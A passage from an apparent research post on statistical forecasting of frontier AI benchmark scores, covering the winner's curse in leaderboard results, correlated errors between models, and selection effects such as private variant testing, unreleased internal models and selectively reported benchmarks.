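The mean rose by 14.6 points in early 2025 partly because weak models left the sample. The second half of 2024 included six Qwen2.5-Coder models and INTELLECT-1, which averaged about 106, and the first half of 2025 included no similar models. Without those seven models, the rise would have been 9.4 points and the forecast 158.8. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the arrival of reasoning models, which raised scores by an amount that was not repeated in the second half of 2025.

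The forecast for the first half of 2026 missed by only 0.4 points because two larger errors in its inputs almost cancelled. The projected mean was 2.3 points too high, but the forecast also left out a wider spread and a rise in the number of releases from 27 to 41, which together added 2.4 points.

The rule forecasts a best score of 167.0 for the second half of 2026, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from chance alone. The first 17 models released after June had an average score of about 155, close to the projected mean. But their spread was only 4.1, and if it stayed there, the forecast would fall to about 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 166.

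Using the median instead of the mean, and estimating the spread from the upper half of the scores, would give forecasts of 158.9 and 160.9 for the two past periods. The larger error shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.8, and the smaller one grows from 0.4 to 1.6. This is weaker evidence than a true backtest, because the median was chosen after the original rule had failed.

### Using only the best models or all of them

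For a fair comparison, each method should use the same information. Five reasoning models had set records by the end of June 2025, and nine had by the end of the year. For the line forecasts in this table, a line is fitted to only the models that had set records by the forecast date, then read on the last day of the next half-year. The last column instead uses Epoch's published line through all 13 models.

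| Method | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change in the best score | 147.5 | 155.1 | 162.5 |
| Line through record-setters | 156.3 | 161.4 | 169.9 |
| Mean, spread and number of models | 164.0 | 162.1 | 167.0 |
| Median, upper spread and number of models | 158.9 | 160.9 | 168.4 |
| Actual best score | 155.1 | 162.5 | |

The line missed by 1.2 points in the first period and 1.1 in the second, while assuming no change missed by 7 points each time. The line was the most accurate method in the first period and the second most accurate in the second. Two periods are too few to establish a ranking, and both came after the switch to reasoning models, when progress was unusually steady. The calculations also use scores from September 2026, which incorporate benchmark results from after the forecast dates.

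Five or nine models can give a better forecast than dozens because scores vary much more in the full sample, which includes the small, cheap models that developers release alongside their best ones. The rule for projecting the mean also relies on the difference between just two half-years. For the second half of 2026, sampling error alone gives the mean projected from 68 models a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with about 0.9 for the line through 13 record-setters.

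The smaller figure is too optimistic because each record must beat the last, so the points always rise and cannot vary freely around the trend line. Ordinary regression treats their errors as independent and does not account for this selection.

Selection can also bias the forecast. If the early records came only from adding more models, a straight line would eventually be too high, because those gains shrink. More generally, the line combines gains in the typical model with gains from a wider spread in scores and from having more models. Between the last two full half-years, the wider spread and the added models accounted for about a third of the rise in the expected best score, and extending the line means assuming that their contribution will continue.

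A forecast based on all models separates these contributions, so an analyst can ask what would happen if, for example, developers released half as many models. But it needs assumptions about the shape of the distribution and which models belong in it. The quantile curves in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* are a compromise, since every model affects the fit but the curves follow the upper edge of the distribution.

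The methods are sensitive to different kinds of error. If Epoch had scored Claude Fable 5 ten points higher, the line's forecast for the end of 2026 would rise by 3.7 points, while the forecast from the mean, spread and number of models would rise by 2.1. If Epoch had instead added one small model with a score of 110 to the first half of 2026, the line's forecast would not change, but the other forecast would rise by more than 4 points.

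That kind of change in the sample is likely. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index focuses on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, so its average describes the models Epoch chose to score. Epoch AI also says that its current method requires each model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. As newer benchmarks become too hard for small models, fewer of those models may qualify, which would raise the average even if developers kept releasing them.

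A forecaster can treat disagreement between the methods as a warning. In mid-2025, the forecast for the end of the year was 156.3 using the line and 164.0 using the mean, spread and number of models. A gap that large was a reason to check which models had entered and left the sample, and the missing small models would have been easy to find. Six months later, the two forecasts were less than a point apart.

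## How much of a top score is luck?

The forecasts so far do not correct the best scores for luck. A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks, and the same model might do better or worse on another set of equally hard tasks. The model with the highest score tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This is known as the winner's curse, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil lease is often the one who most overestimated its value.

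### Ten equally good models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's N tasks as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. A model's true accuracy, p, is the share of that whole supply it would solve. The typical distance between its score and p, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For a model with a true accuracy of 80% on a 500-task benchmark, the standard error of the score is 1.8 points. If ten models all have that accuracy and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 82.8%. The extra 2.8 points are due to chance.

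The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can solve a problem in one language can often solve it in another. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions therefore gave a score about as precise as 700 unrelated questions would have given.

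In practice the models' errors are not independent either, because every model faces the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, all the scores go up together, which doesn't help any one model win. Only luck that the models don't share produces a winner's curse. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the expected overstatement among n equally good models is

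c(n) × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the difference between two models' scores usually has about the same variance as a single score. If the models' errors were independent, the difference would have twice that variance, so the result implies that their errors have a correlation of about 0.5. This correlation lowers the overstatement in the example from 2.8 points to 1.9.

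Wang divides the noise in a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of tasks and is largely shared by similar models. The other comes from the answers, since a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeated runs average out the noise in the answers. If the ten models found exactly the same tasks hard, running each of them four times would halve the 1.9-point overstatement.

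Most papers on AI agents report a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files). Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Their standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make answers as repeatable as possible.

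The computers that run a test can affect a score as much as luck does. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added 1.5 points. Choosing the highest score favours a generous setup just as it favours a lucky run, although differences between setups aren't random in the way that answers are. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

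### When the models really differ

Ten equal models are the worst case, because luck alone decides the winner. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for models that differ:

overstatement = c(n) × √(V(1 − λ))

V is the variance of the errors. The reliability, λ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. When λ is 0, the models are equally good, and when it is close to 1, the top model ranks first almost entirely because of its ability.

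Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5's ECI score implies an error with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The scores of the 41 models released in the first half of 2026 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If the other models' errors are similar in size, error accounts for about 14% of the variance in scores, and λ is about 0.86. The formula then puts the expected overstatement of the best score at roughly 1.6 points, or six weeks of progress.

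The index's Bayesian method does not remove this overstatement. According to Epoch AI, it starts from a flat prior, which treats every capability within a wide range as equally likely. So it does not pull an unusually high estimate towards those of the other models.

The true overstatement may be lower, because some of the uncertainty is shared across models. Epoch fixes the scale using two models whose scores it treats as exact, so an error in either score shifts or stretches the scale for all the other models. If half the error variance were common to all 41 models, the overstatement would be about 0.8 points.

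### Correcting fourteen leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks. They define the bias at each rank as the average difference between the score of the model that lands there and that model's true accuracy. When several equally good models lead and a clear gap separates them from the rest, the bias at the top is approximately

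δ / √N

The bias δ depends on how many models share the lead, how noisy their results are and how strongly their errors are correlated. In the ten-model example, δ is 62 points with independent errors and 44 points with a correlation of 0.5. Halving δ requires four times as many tasks.

Nobody knows δ for a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues estimated the bias by bootstrapping:

1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each one.
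2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and take the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller set of tasks is noisier.

The method treats scores on the full benchmark as the models' true scores, and scores on the drawn tasks as their benchmark scores. The researchers set the number of drawn tasks, m, to N^0.9, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, m is 268. Drawing all 500 would work less well, because the method would treat chance gaps between equally good models as real. The extra noise in a smaller draw hides those gaps.

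The method assumes that the set of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, but it allows any pattern of correlation between models on the same task. The proof that it works also assumes that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, which Xu and colleagues present as an approximation for models that are too close to separate.

To test the correction, they split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average gap between the winner's two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. It was less accurate on some individual benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a collection of varied tests, it removed only 4.6 points of a 7.8-point gap. On the airline part of Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, it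 subtracted 5.9 points for a gap of 4.4.

They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true accuracy. The correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's accuracy from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the root-mean-square error fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction subtracts the average amount of luck, and a particular winner may have had more or less than that.

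The same resamples show how stable each model's rank is. For each model, Xu and colleagues found a range of ranks that included its rank in at least 80% of the resamples, then grouped neighbouring models whose ranges all shared a rank. The last column below gives the number of models in the top group.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction (points) | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
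| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.54 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The corrections for the 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were above 1 point. Twelve benchmarks had more than one model in the leading group.

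Benchmarks with the fewest tasks get the largest corrections, but the size of the correction also depends on how close the top scores are. The retail and telecom parts of Tau2-Bench have the same number of tasks and models, yet the retail correction is 12 times as large because the telecom leader is well ahead of the others. When one model is clearly ahead, the method can overcorrect. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60%, luck inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points.

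### Why small records are weak evidence

Each of the 173 entries for SWE-bench Verified combines a model with a scaffold. In February 2026, two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowers that score to 78.3%. The two entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%.

The size of the leading group, 13, depends on the analysts' choices. It grows to 29 if they require the ranges to cover 99% of the results instead of 80%, and shrinks to 4 if they assume that tasks from the same software project rise or fall in difficulty together. That assumption barely changes the estimated overstatement.

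During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. This comparison is approximate because the correction was estimated for the leaders of February 2026, not for earlier ones.

Luck alone could easily produce rises of this size. Suppose 13 entries arrive one after another, each with a true accuracy of 79%. By the 1/n rule for records, they should set about 2.2 new records after the first entry. With 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the best score should rise by 2.1 points in total, or about 1 point per record. A single rise of 0.8 points is therefore weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

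A long series of small records is much stronger evidence than a single one, because each further gain from luck alone requires many more entries. Raising the best score by another 2.1 points through luck would require increasing the number of equally good entries from 13 to about 1,400. If many small rises add up to 10 points, most of that gain must come from real improvement or another cause besides chance, such as test questions leaking into training data.

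### How luck changes a trend

A forecaster who fits a line to best scores is fitting the sum of two things:

best score = true accuracy of the top model + overstatement

If the overstatement is constant, the trend line has the right slope, but its estimates and forecasts of ability are too high. Its forecasts of future top scores are still sound, since luck should raise those scores about as much as it raised past ones. With an overstatement of 1.6 points on the ECI, the line would reach any given level of ability about six weeks before the models did.

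When progress is steady, the number of serious rivals stays roughly constant, so it is reasonable to guess at first that the best score overstates true accuracy by a constant amount. But if the top becomes more crowded, the overstatement grows and distorts the trend. Suppose the best models' true accuracy rises by 5 points a year on a benchmark with 500 tasks, while the number of equally good models at the top grows from 2 to 13 in the first year and to 24 in the second. If the noise stays at its level for 80% accuracy, the overstatement grows from 0.7 points to 2.1 and then to 2.5. The best score therefore rises by 6.4 points in the first year and 5.4 in the second, so progress seems to slow down even though true accuracy is rising steadily.

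Changing the number of tasks has a more abrupt effect. If a benchmark with ten equally good leaders grew from 125 tasks to 500, the overstatement would fall from 3.9 points to 1.9, and the top score would probably drop by about 2 points even if the models didn't change. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the winner's expected overstatement to half a point, and about 10,000 for a quarter of a point.

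Dropping a few tasks from a benchmark hardly changes the amount of luck in a score, but it can change the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of trouble with the test environment. The smaller set would make the winner's curse about 2% larger. But if a model scored 70% on the 477 problems and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

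Faulty questions also add noise. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version. Epoch rescales the results to make a perfect score possible, in effect dividing them by 0.57. This also multiplies the noise by about 1.75.

Luck adds fewer percentage points to the top score as accuracy approaches 100%, because the standard error shrinks. With ten equally good models, 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the top score overstates the winner's true accuracy by an average of 2.4 points when that accuracy is 50%, and by 1.1 points when it is 95%. In log-odds, the overstatement grows from 0.10 to 0.22. As scores on a benchmark approach 100%, luck therefore makes progress look slightly too slow in percentages and slightly too fast in log-odds.

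Noise can also alter the number of records. *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error* (2013) simulated quantities that change by a random step each time. Noise multiplied the number of records by a constant factor, but the count still grew with the square root of the number of steps. This result applies only loosely to AI scores, which have a strong upward drift, but it suggests that comparing record counts between two equally noisy periods is safer than interpreting one count alone.

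Luck can account for only a small part of the ECI trend. Even if the overstatement had grown from zero for o1-mini in September 2024 to 1.6 points for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it would have added about 0.9 points a year to a slope of 14.2.

### The best of several settings

Some of the luck enters before anyone compares models, because the ECI uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking time and hosting company. That score shows what the model can really do if extra thinking time helps, but if the settings are equally good, it is higher than the others only by luck.

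Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 80% tries the same 500 tasks once under each of four equally good settings, so that only the noise in its answers differs. By Wang's rule, that noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The best of the four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations too high, or about 1.3 percentage points. That corresponds to 0.4 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and 1.0 on one with WeirdML's.

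Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove this bias. Ordinary errors are high on some benchmarks and low on others, so they partly cancel, but taking the best setting pushes every score up. Fowler and colleagues had to correct for the same kind of bias when they chose the best model for each question. Developers also create it when they privately test several variants and publish only the best result.

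The bias would cancel out if every model had the same number of settings, because only differences matter on the ECI scale. But reasoning models often come with several levels of thinking effort, which earlier models lacked, so the index may slightly exaggerate how much reasoning models improved on them.

Luck matters less when higher effort improves the answers, as it often does, because the top-scoring setting may then actually be the best. Epoch AI also reduces the luck by repeating many of its own tests, running most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on its mock AIME. Sixteen runs cut the noise in the answers to a quarter, which would reduce the 1.3-point overstatement to about 0.3.

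Repeating a test doesn't remove differences caused by testers' settings. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in how the two organisations ran the test. A forecaster who switched from one source to the other could see a 10-point change for the same model.

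## Are the scored models independent and fairly sampled?

The formula for the expected best score assumes that models are independent draws from one distribution and that the scored models are a fair sample of those that exist; neither assumption holds for AI models. Running a test many times makes a model's score more precise, but it doesn't show how that model came to be in the data.

### Why models resemble one another

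Most developers train on much of the same public text and read the same research papers, so their models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Many models are also closely related, because developers turn one base model into many post-trained versions, release several sizes of one design together, and use distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

On 9 July 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which score 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2 on the ECI. All three are among the five best of July's 12 models. Three models picked at random from the 12 would all be in the top five less than 5% of the time. The release added three models to the count, but Terra and Luna had little chance of beating Sol.

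The same pattern holds across companies. In new calculations from Epoch AI's scores, the correlation between two models from the same company was about 0.31 in the first half of 2026, which means that lasting differences between companies account for roughly a third of the variance in scores. This estimate is rough because it covers only 12 companies.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. For 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

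Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others and the official answer is sometimes mistaken. But Kim and colleagues also found that, after allowing for other factors, agreement on the Open LLM Leaderboard was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more often even when they came from different companies. Models near the frontier may therefore be less independent of one another than models in general.

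### How a shared shock affects the best score

The simplest model of dependence gives every pair of scores the same correlation, ρ. Each score has a part that all the models share and a part of its own:

X(model i) = μ + σ(√ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Yᵢ)

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of a single score. Z is the shared shock and Yᵢ is the model's own luck or skill, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Since Z moves every score equally, it doesn't affect which model wins. The best score is

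X(n) = μ + σ√ρ Z + σ√(1 − ρ) × (the largest Yᵢ)

Z averages zero and the largest Yᵢ averages c(n), so the expected best score is

μ + √(1 − ρ) × σ × c(n)

In the earlier example of 100 models with a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, the expected best score was 80.1 when scores were independent. A correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores lowers it to 74.2.

The spread measured in a single period does not need this correction. All the models in a period share the same Z, so their scores vary around one another with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), not σ. The spread of 5.3 ECI points for the first half of 2026 therefore already includes the factor √(1 − ρ), which is why the formula for independent scores could match the best score of that half-year even though the models were related. Multiplying by the factor again would count the correlation twice.

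The shared shock matters when forecasting the next period, because nobody knows the next Z. The arrival of reasoning models was one such shock. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. Scores rose across the whole field, and nobody could have predicted the size of that rise from the spread of scores in mid-2024.

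Several periods are needed to estimate the size of such shocks. The average ECI scores of the four half-years from July 2024 to June 2026 deviate from a straight line with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Chance differences between individual models add about 2.5 points to the uncertainty of the best score. Combining the two gives

√(3.6² + 2.5²) = 4.4 points

A 90% range for the next best score would then be about 7 points either side of the forecast, compared with 4 if the models were independent. The 7-point figure is based on only four averages, and the small models in the 2024 sample exaggerate the scatter, so the true figure could be considerably lower.

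### The effective number of models

Statisticians often express dependence as an effective sample size. The average of n equally correlated scores varies as much as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

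As the number of models n grows, the effective number of independent models approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand models would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent ones. This explains why a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model at 71.8%.

But that effective number applies to averages and votes, and using it to calculate the expected best score gives a result that is far too low. With two independent models in the first half of 2026, the expected best ECI score would have been 153.6, almost 9 points below the actual one. Adding models keeps raising the expected maximum even when a large shock affects all their scores, because each score also varies independently. If 41 models have a correlation of 0.39, they are equivalent to 2.5 independent models for estimating the average but about 14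 for the expected best.

Kohli also measured correlation between errors on particular questions, not between overall scores, and two models can have the same ECI score but fail on completely different questions. The correlation between models from the same company is more relevant to a forecast of the average ECI score. Allowing for it reduces the 41 models to the equivalent of about 18 independent ones and raises the standard error of their average score from 0.8 points to 1.3.

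Correlated errors on individual questions matter most for the per-question frontier, since a second model adds nothing if it fails on the same questions as the first. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and counted the questions that all of them got wrong. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, the count was 2.5 to 8.3 times higher than the correlations between pairs of models implied. A forecaster who used only those correlations would therefore overestimate the benefit of combining models. When the same science questions came with multiple-choice options, there were almost none that all the models got wrong. Lucky guesses probably explain part of that difference.

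### Counting one model per company

Keeping only each company's best model is a simple way to reduce dependence. The table for the first half of 2026 has models from twelve companies, with one to eight from each. OpenAI and Alibaba have the most.

| Sample, January–June 2026 | Models | Mean | Spread | Expected best | Actual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 41 | 150.6 | 5.3 | 162.2 | 162.5 |
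| Best model from each company | 12 | 151.9 | 6.1 | 161.8 | 162.5 |

The two expected scores are nearly equal because the smaller sample's higher mean and wider spread make up for its lower count. The smaller sample is also less sensitive to weak models. Leaving out Mistral and NVIDIA, the two lowest-scoring companies, would change its expected best score by only 0.7 points.

The choice of sample matters more when release habits change. If all 12 companies had released only their best models, the best score would still have been 162.5. But a forecaster who kept the full sample's mean and spread and lowered the count from 41 models to 12 would have expected 159.2, an error that counting companies instead of models avoids.

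Using each company's best score has problems too. That score is itself a maximum, so a company with eight releases has more chances at a high score than a company with one. The 12 scores also don't look much like a sample from a normal distribution, because Anthropic and OpenAI are at least 7 points ahead of every other company. If those two companies stay ahead, a forecaster will learn more about the next record from their plans than from the number of companies.

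### Five filters between training and the data

A model enters a forecaster's dataset only if a developer trains it, chooses it over other versions and releases it, and someone tests it on suitable benchmarks. Selection at each stage can bias estimates of the frontier's level, its slope over time, or both.

| Filter | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope | Data that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
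| Developers keep the best of several training runs | Raises it above a typical run | Changes it only if the number of runs changes | Scores for every run, including abandoned ones |
| Developers publish the variant with the best test score | Raises it | Changes it only if private testing grows or shrinks | All private scores, or a fresh test of the winner |
| Developers keep some strong models unreleased | Lowers it | Lowers it while the gap to public models grows | Dated scores for internal models |
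| Some released models have too few scores | Lowers it if a record-setter is missing | Lowers it if the missing models are recent | The same tests for every release |
| Developers choose which benchmark results to report | Raises it | Changes it if reporting habits change | Full results on a fixed set of benchmarks |

### The best of several training runs

Training the same design twice gives different results because each run starts from different random values and developers vary settings such as the learning rate. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should report how the expected score of their best model changes with the number of runs they tried. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better method or from more runs. Their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in several published papers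 ranged from hours to weeks.

Their estimate takes the scores from a set of completed runs and calculates the expected best of n draws, with the same weights that Cazals and colleagues used for firms. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased downward because the same run can be drawn more than once. Suppose five runs score 70, 72, 73, 75 and 80. Five draws with replacement miss the top run about a third of the time, so the estimated best of five is 78.2 instead of 80. Averaging the maximum over every possible set of n different runs removes the bias.

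If runs of a frontier model truly differ, choosing the best one gives users a better model, so the choice distorts only an estimate of what a typical run achieves. It should also have little effect on the slope of the ECI frontier, which rises by about 14 points a year. If runs of one design have a standard deviation of 1 ECI point, the best of 10 is about 1.5 points above the average run. Raising the number of runs to 100 the next year would add another 1.0 point, and raising it to 1,000 the year after would add 0.7.

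### Private variants on a public leaderboard

If developers choose among finished variants by the same score that they publish, luck tends to inflate the published score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million comparisons between models. They found that the site let some developers test many variants anonymously and publish only their preferred variant's score. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

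To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The published margins of error for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of 17 points. The best of 10 identical variants would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22, according to the formula for the expected maximum. Larger gains require variants that really differ in how much people like their answers.

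Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their two summaries of the result differ. One gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and the other gives about 50 points for 20. The variants' measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second. The experiment with identical copies supports neither figure, although it confirms that resubmitting a model can improve its rank.

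If Chatbot Arena discarded the votes from private testing and scored the chosen variant on new votes, most of the luck would disappear. Real differences between variants would remain, including any that come from tuning a model to its users' tastes. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on each developer's private variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

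This filter affects some forecasts more than others. Pimpale and colleagues based their published forecasts on Chatbot Arena ratings, so private testing could have influenced those forecasts directly. The 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for the ECI don't include Chatbot Arena.

### Models that developers haven't released

The best public score is a lower bound on the best score any model could get, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. In May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast. By April 2026, the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast.

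A constant delay between internal and public models lowers the public frontier but does not change its slope. At 14.2 ECI points a year, a three-month delay puts the best public model about 3.5 points behind the best internal one. If the delay grew from two months to four over a year, the public frontier would advance by only ten months' worth of progress in that year. Its slope would fall to 11.8 points a year even though the developers had not slowed down.

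The best outside evidence on internal models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, as well as data on computing power and staffing. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

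Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that recent internal, unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but the internal models make that reading hard to defend.

In Epoch's public scores, nearly all the evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up comes from one model, Claude Fable 5. Seven Anthropic models set new company records between February 2024 and September 2025, and a line through their scores rises by 13.2 points a year. A line through the next five record-setting models, from November 2025 to June 2026, rises by 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. Without Claude Fable 5, the last of the five, the later slope is only 14.3 points a year.

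METR's estimate also has selection problems. It covers only Anthropic's models, and when METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Different ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

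Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR itself did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The assessment is good evidence that public scores understate recent progress at Anthropic, but it doesn't give forecasters a correction for the frontier as a whole.

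### Models without enough scores

Epoch AI requires a model to have at least four benchmark scores, which keeps out very uncertain estimates but can also exclude frontier models. The newest models have had the least time to be tested, and outside testers may not have access to the strongest ones. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch had published no official ECI score for Mythos, although other people's estimates put it on the existing trend.

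Claude Mythos 5 is also missing from Epoch's September table. Before the model was deployed, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve. METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities with those tasks, but judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend. A missing model can therefore be stronger than the public models without indicating faster progress.

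Suppose Mythos 5 would have scored 3 points more than Claude Fable 5, which came out on the day METR published its evaluation. If Mythos 5 replaced Fable 5 as the record-setter on that date, the slope of Epoch's trend line would rise from 14.2 to 14.9 points a year, and the forecast for the end of 2026 would rise by 1.1 points. These effects are modest because 12 earlier record-setters also determine the line, but including the one missing model would raise the best score to date by the full 3 points.

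Accepting models with fewer scores would bring in some of the missing models, but it would also add more uncertain estimates. Some existing estimates are already very uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 90% interval 3 points wide, while the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released the same week, is 17 points wide. With more estimates this uncertain, the top-ranked model would more often be there by chance. A forecaster can instead keep the current minimum number of scores and calculate the frontier twice, once without the missing models and once with a plausible range of scores for them.

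### The choice of benchmarks

The final filter is the set of tests a model has taken. The ECI formula can handle missing results if the reason they are missing is unrelated to how well the model did on those tests compared with its general ability. That condition fails when a developer publishes only flattering results.

For example, suppose a developer runs eight equally informative benchmarks, and the capability implied by each varies around the model's true ECI score with a standard deviation of 3 points. Publishing all eight results would give an unbiased estimate, but the developer could publish only the best four and still satisfy the rule of at least four scores. That would overstate the model's score by about 2.2 points.

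Epoch limits selective reporting by running 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and taking 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 rely on scores reported by developers. These 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, that no longer separate the strongest models, so selective reporting on them should affect the early part of the trend more than recent records.

Developers have much more complete data than they publish. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks for that model and others. If every developer published scores like these at each release, a forecaster could choose the benchmarks before seeing the results.

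## How well have forecasts from past best results held up?

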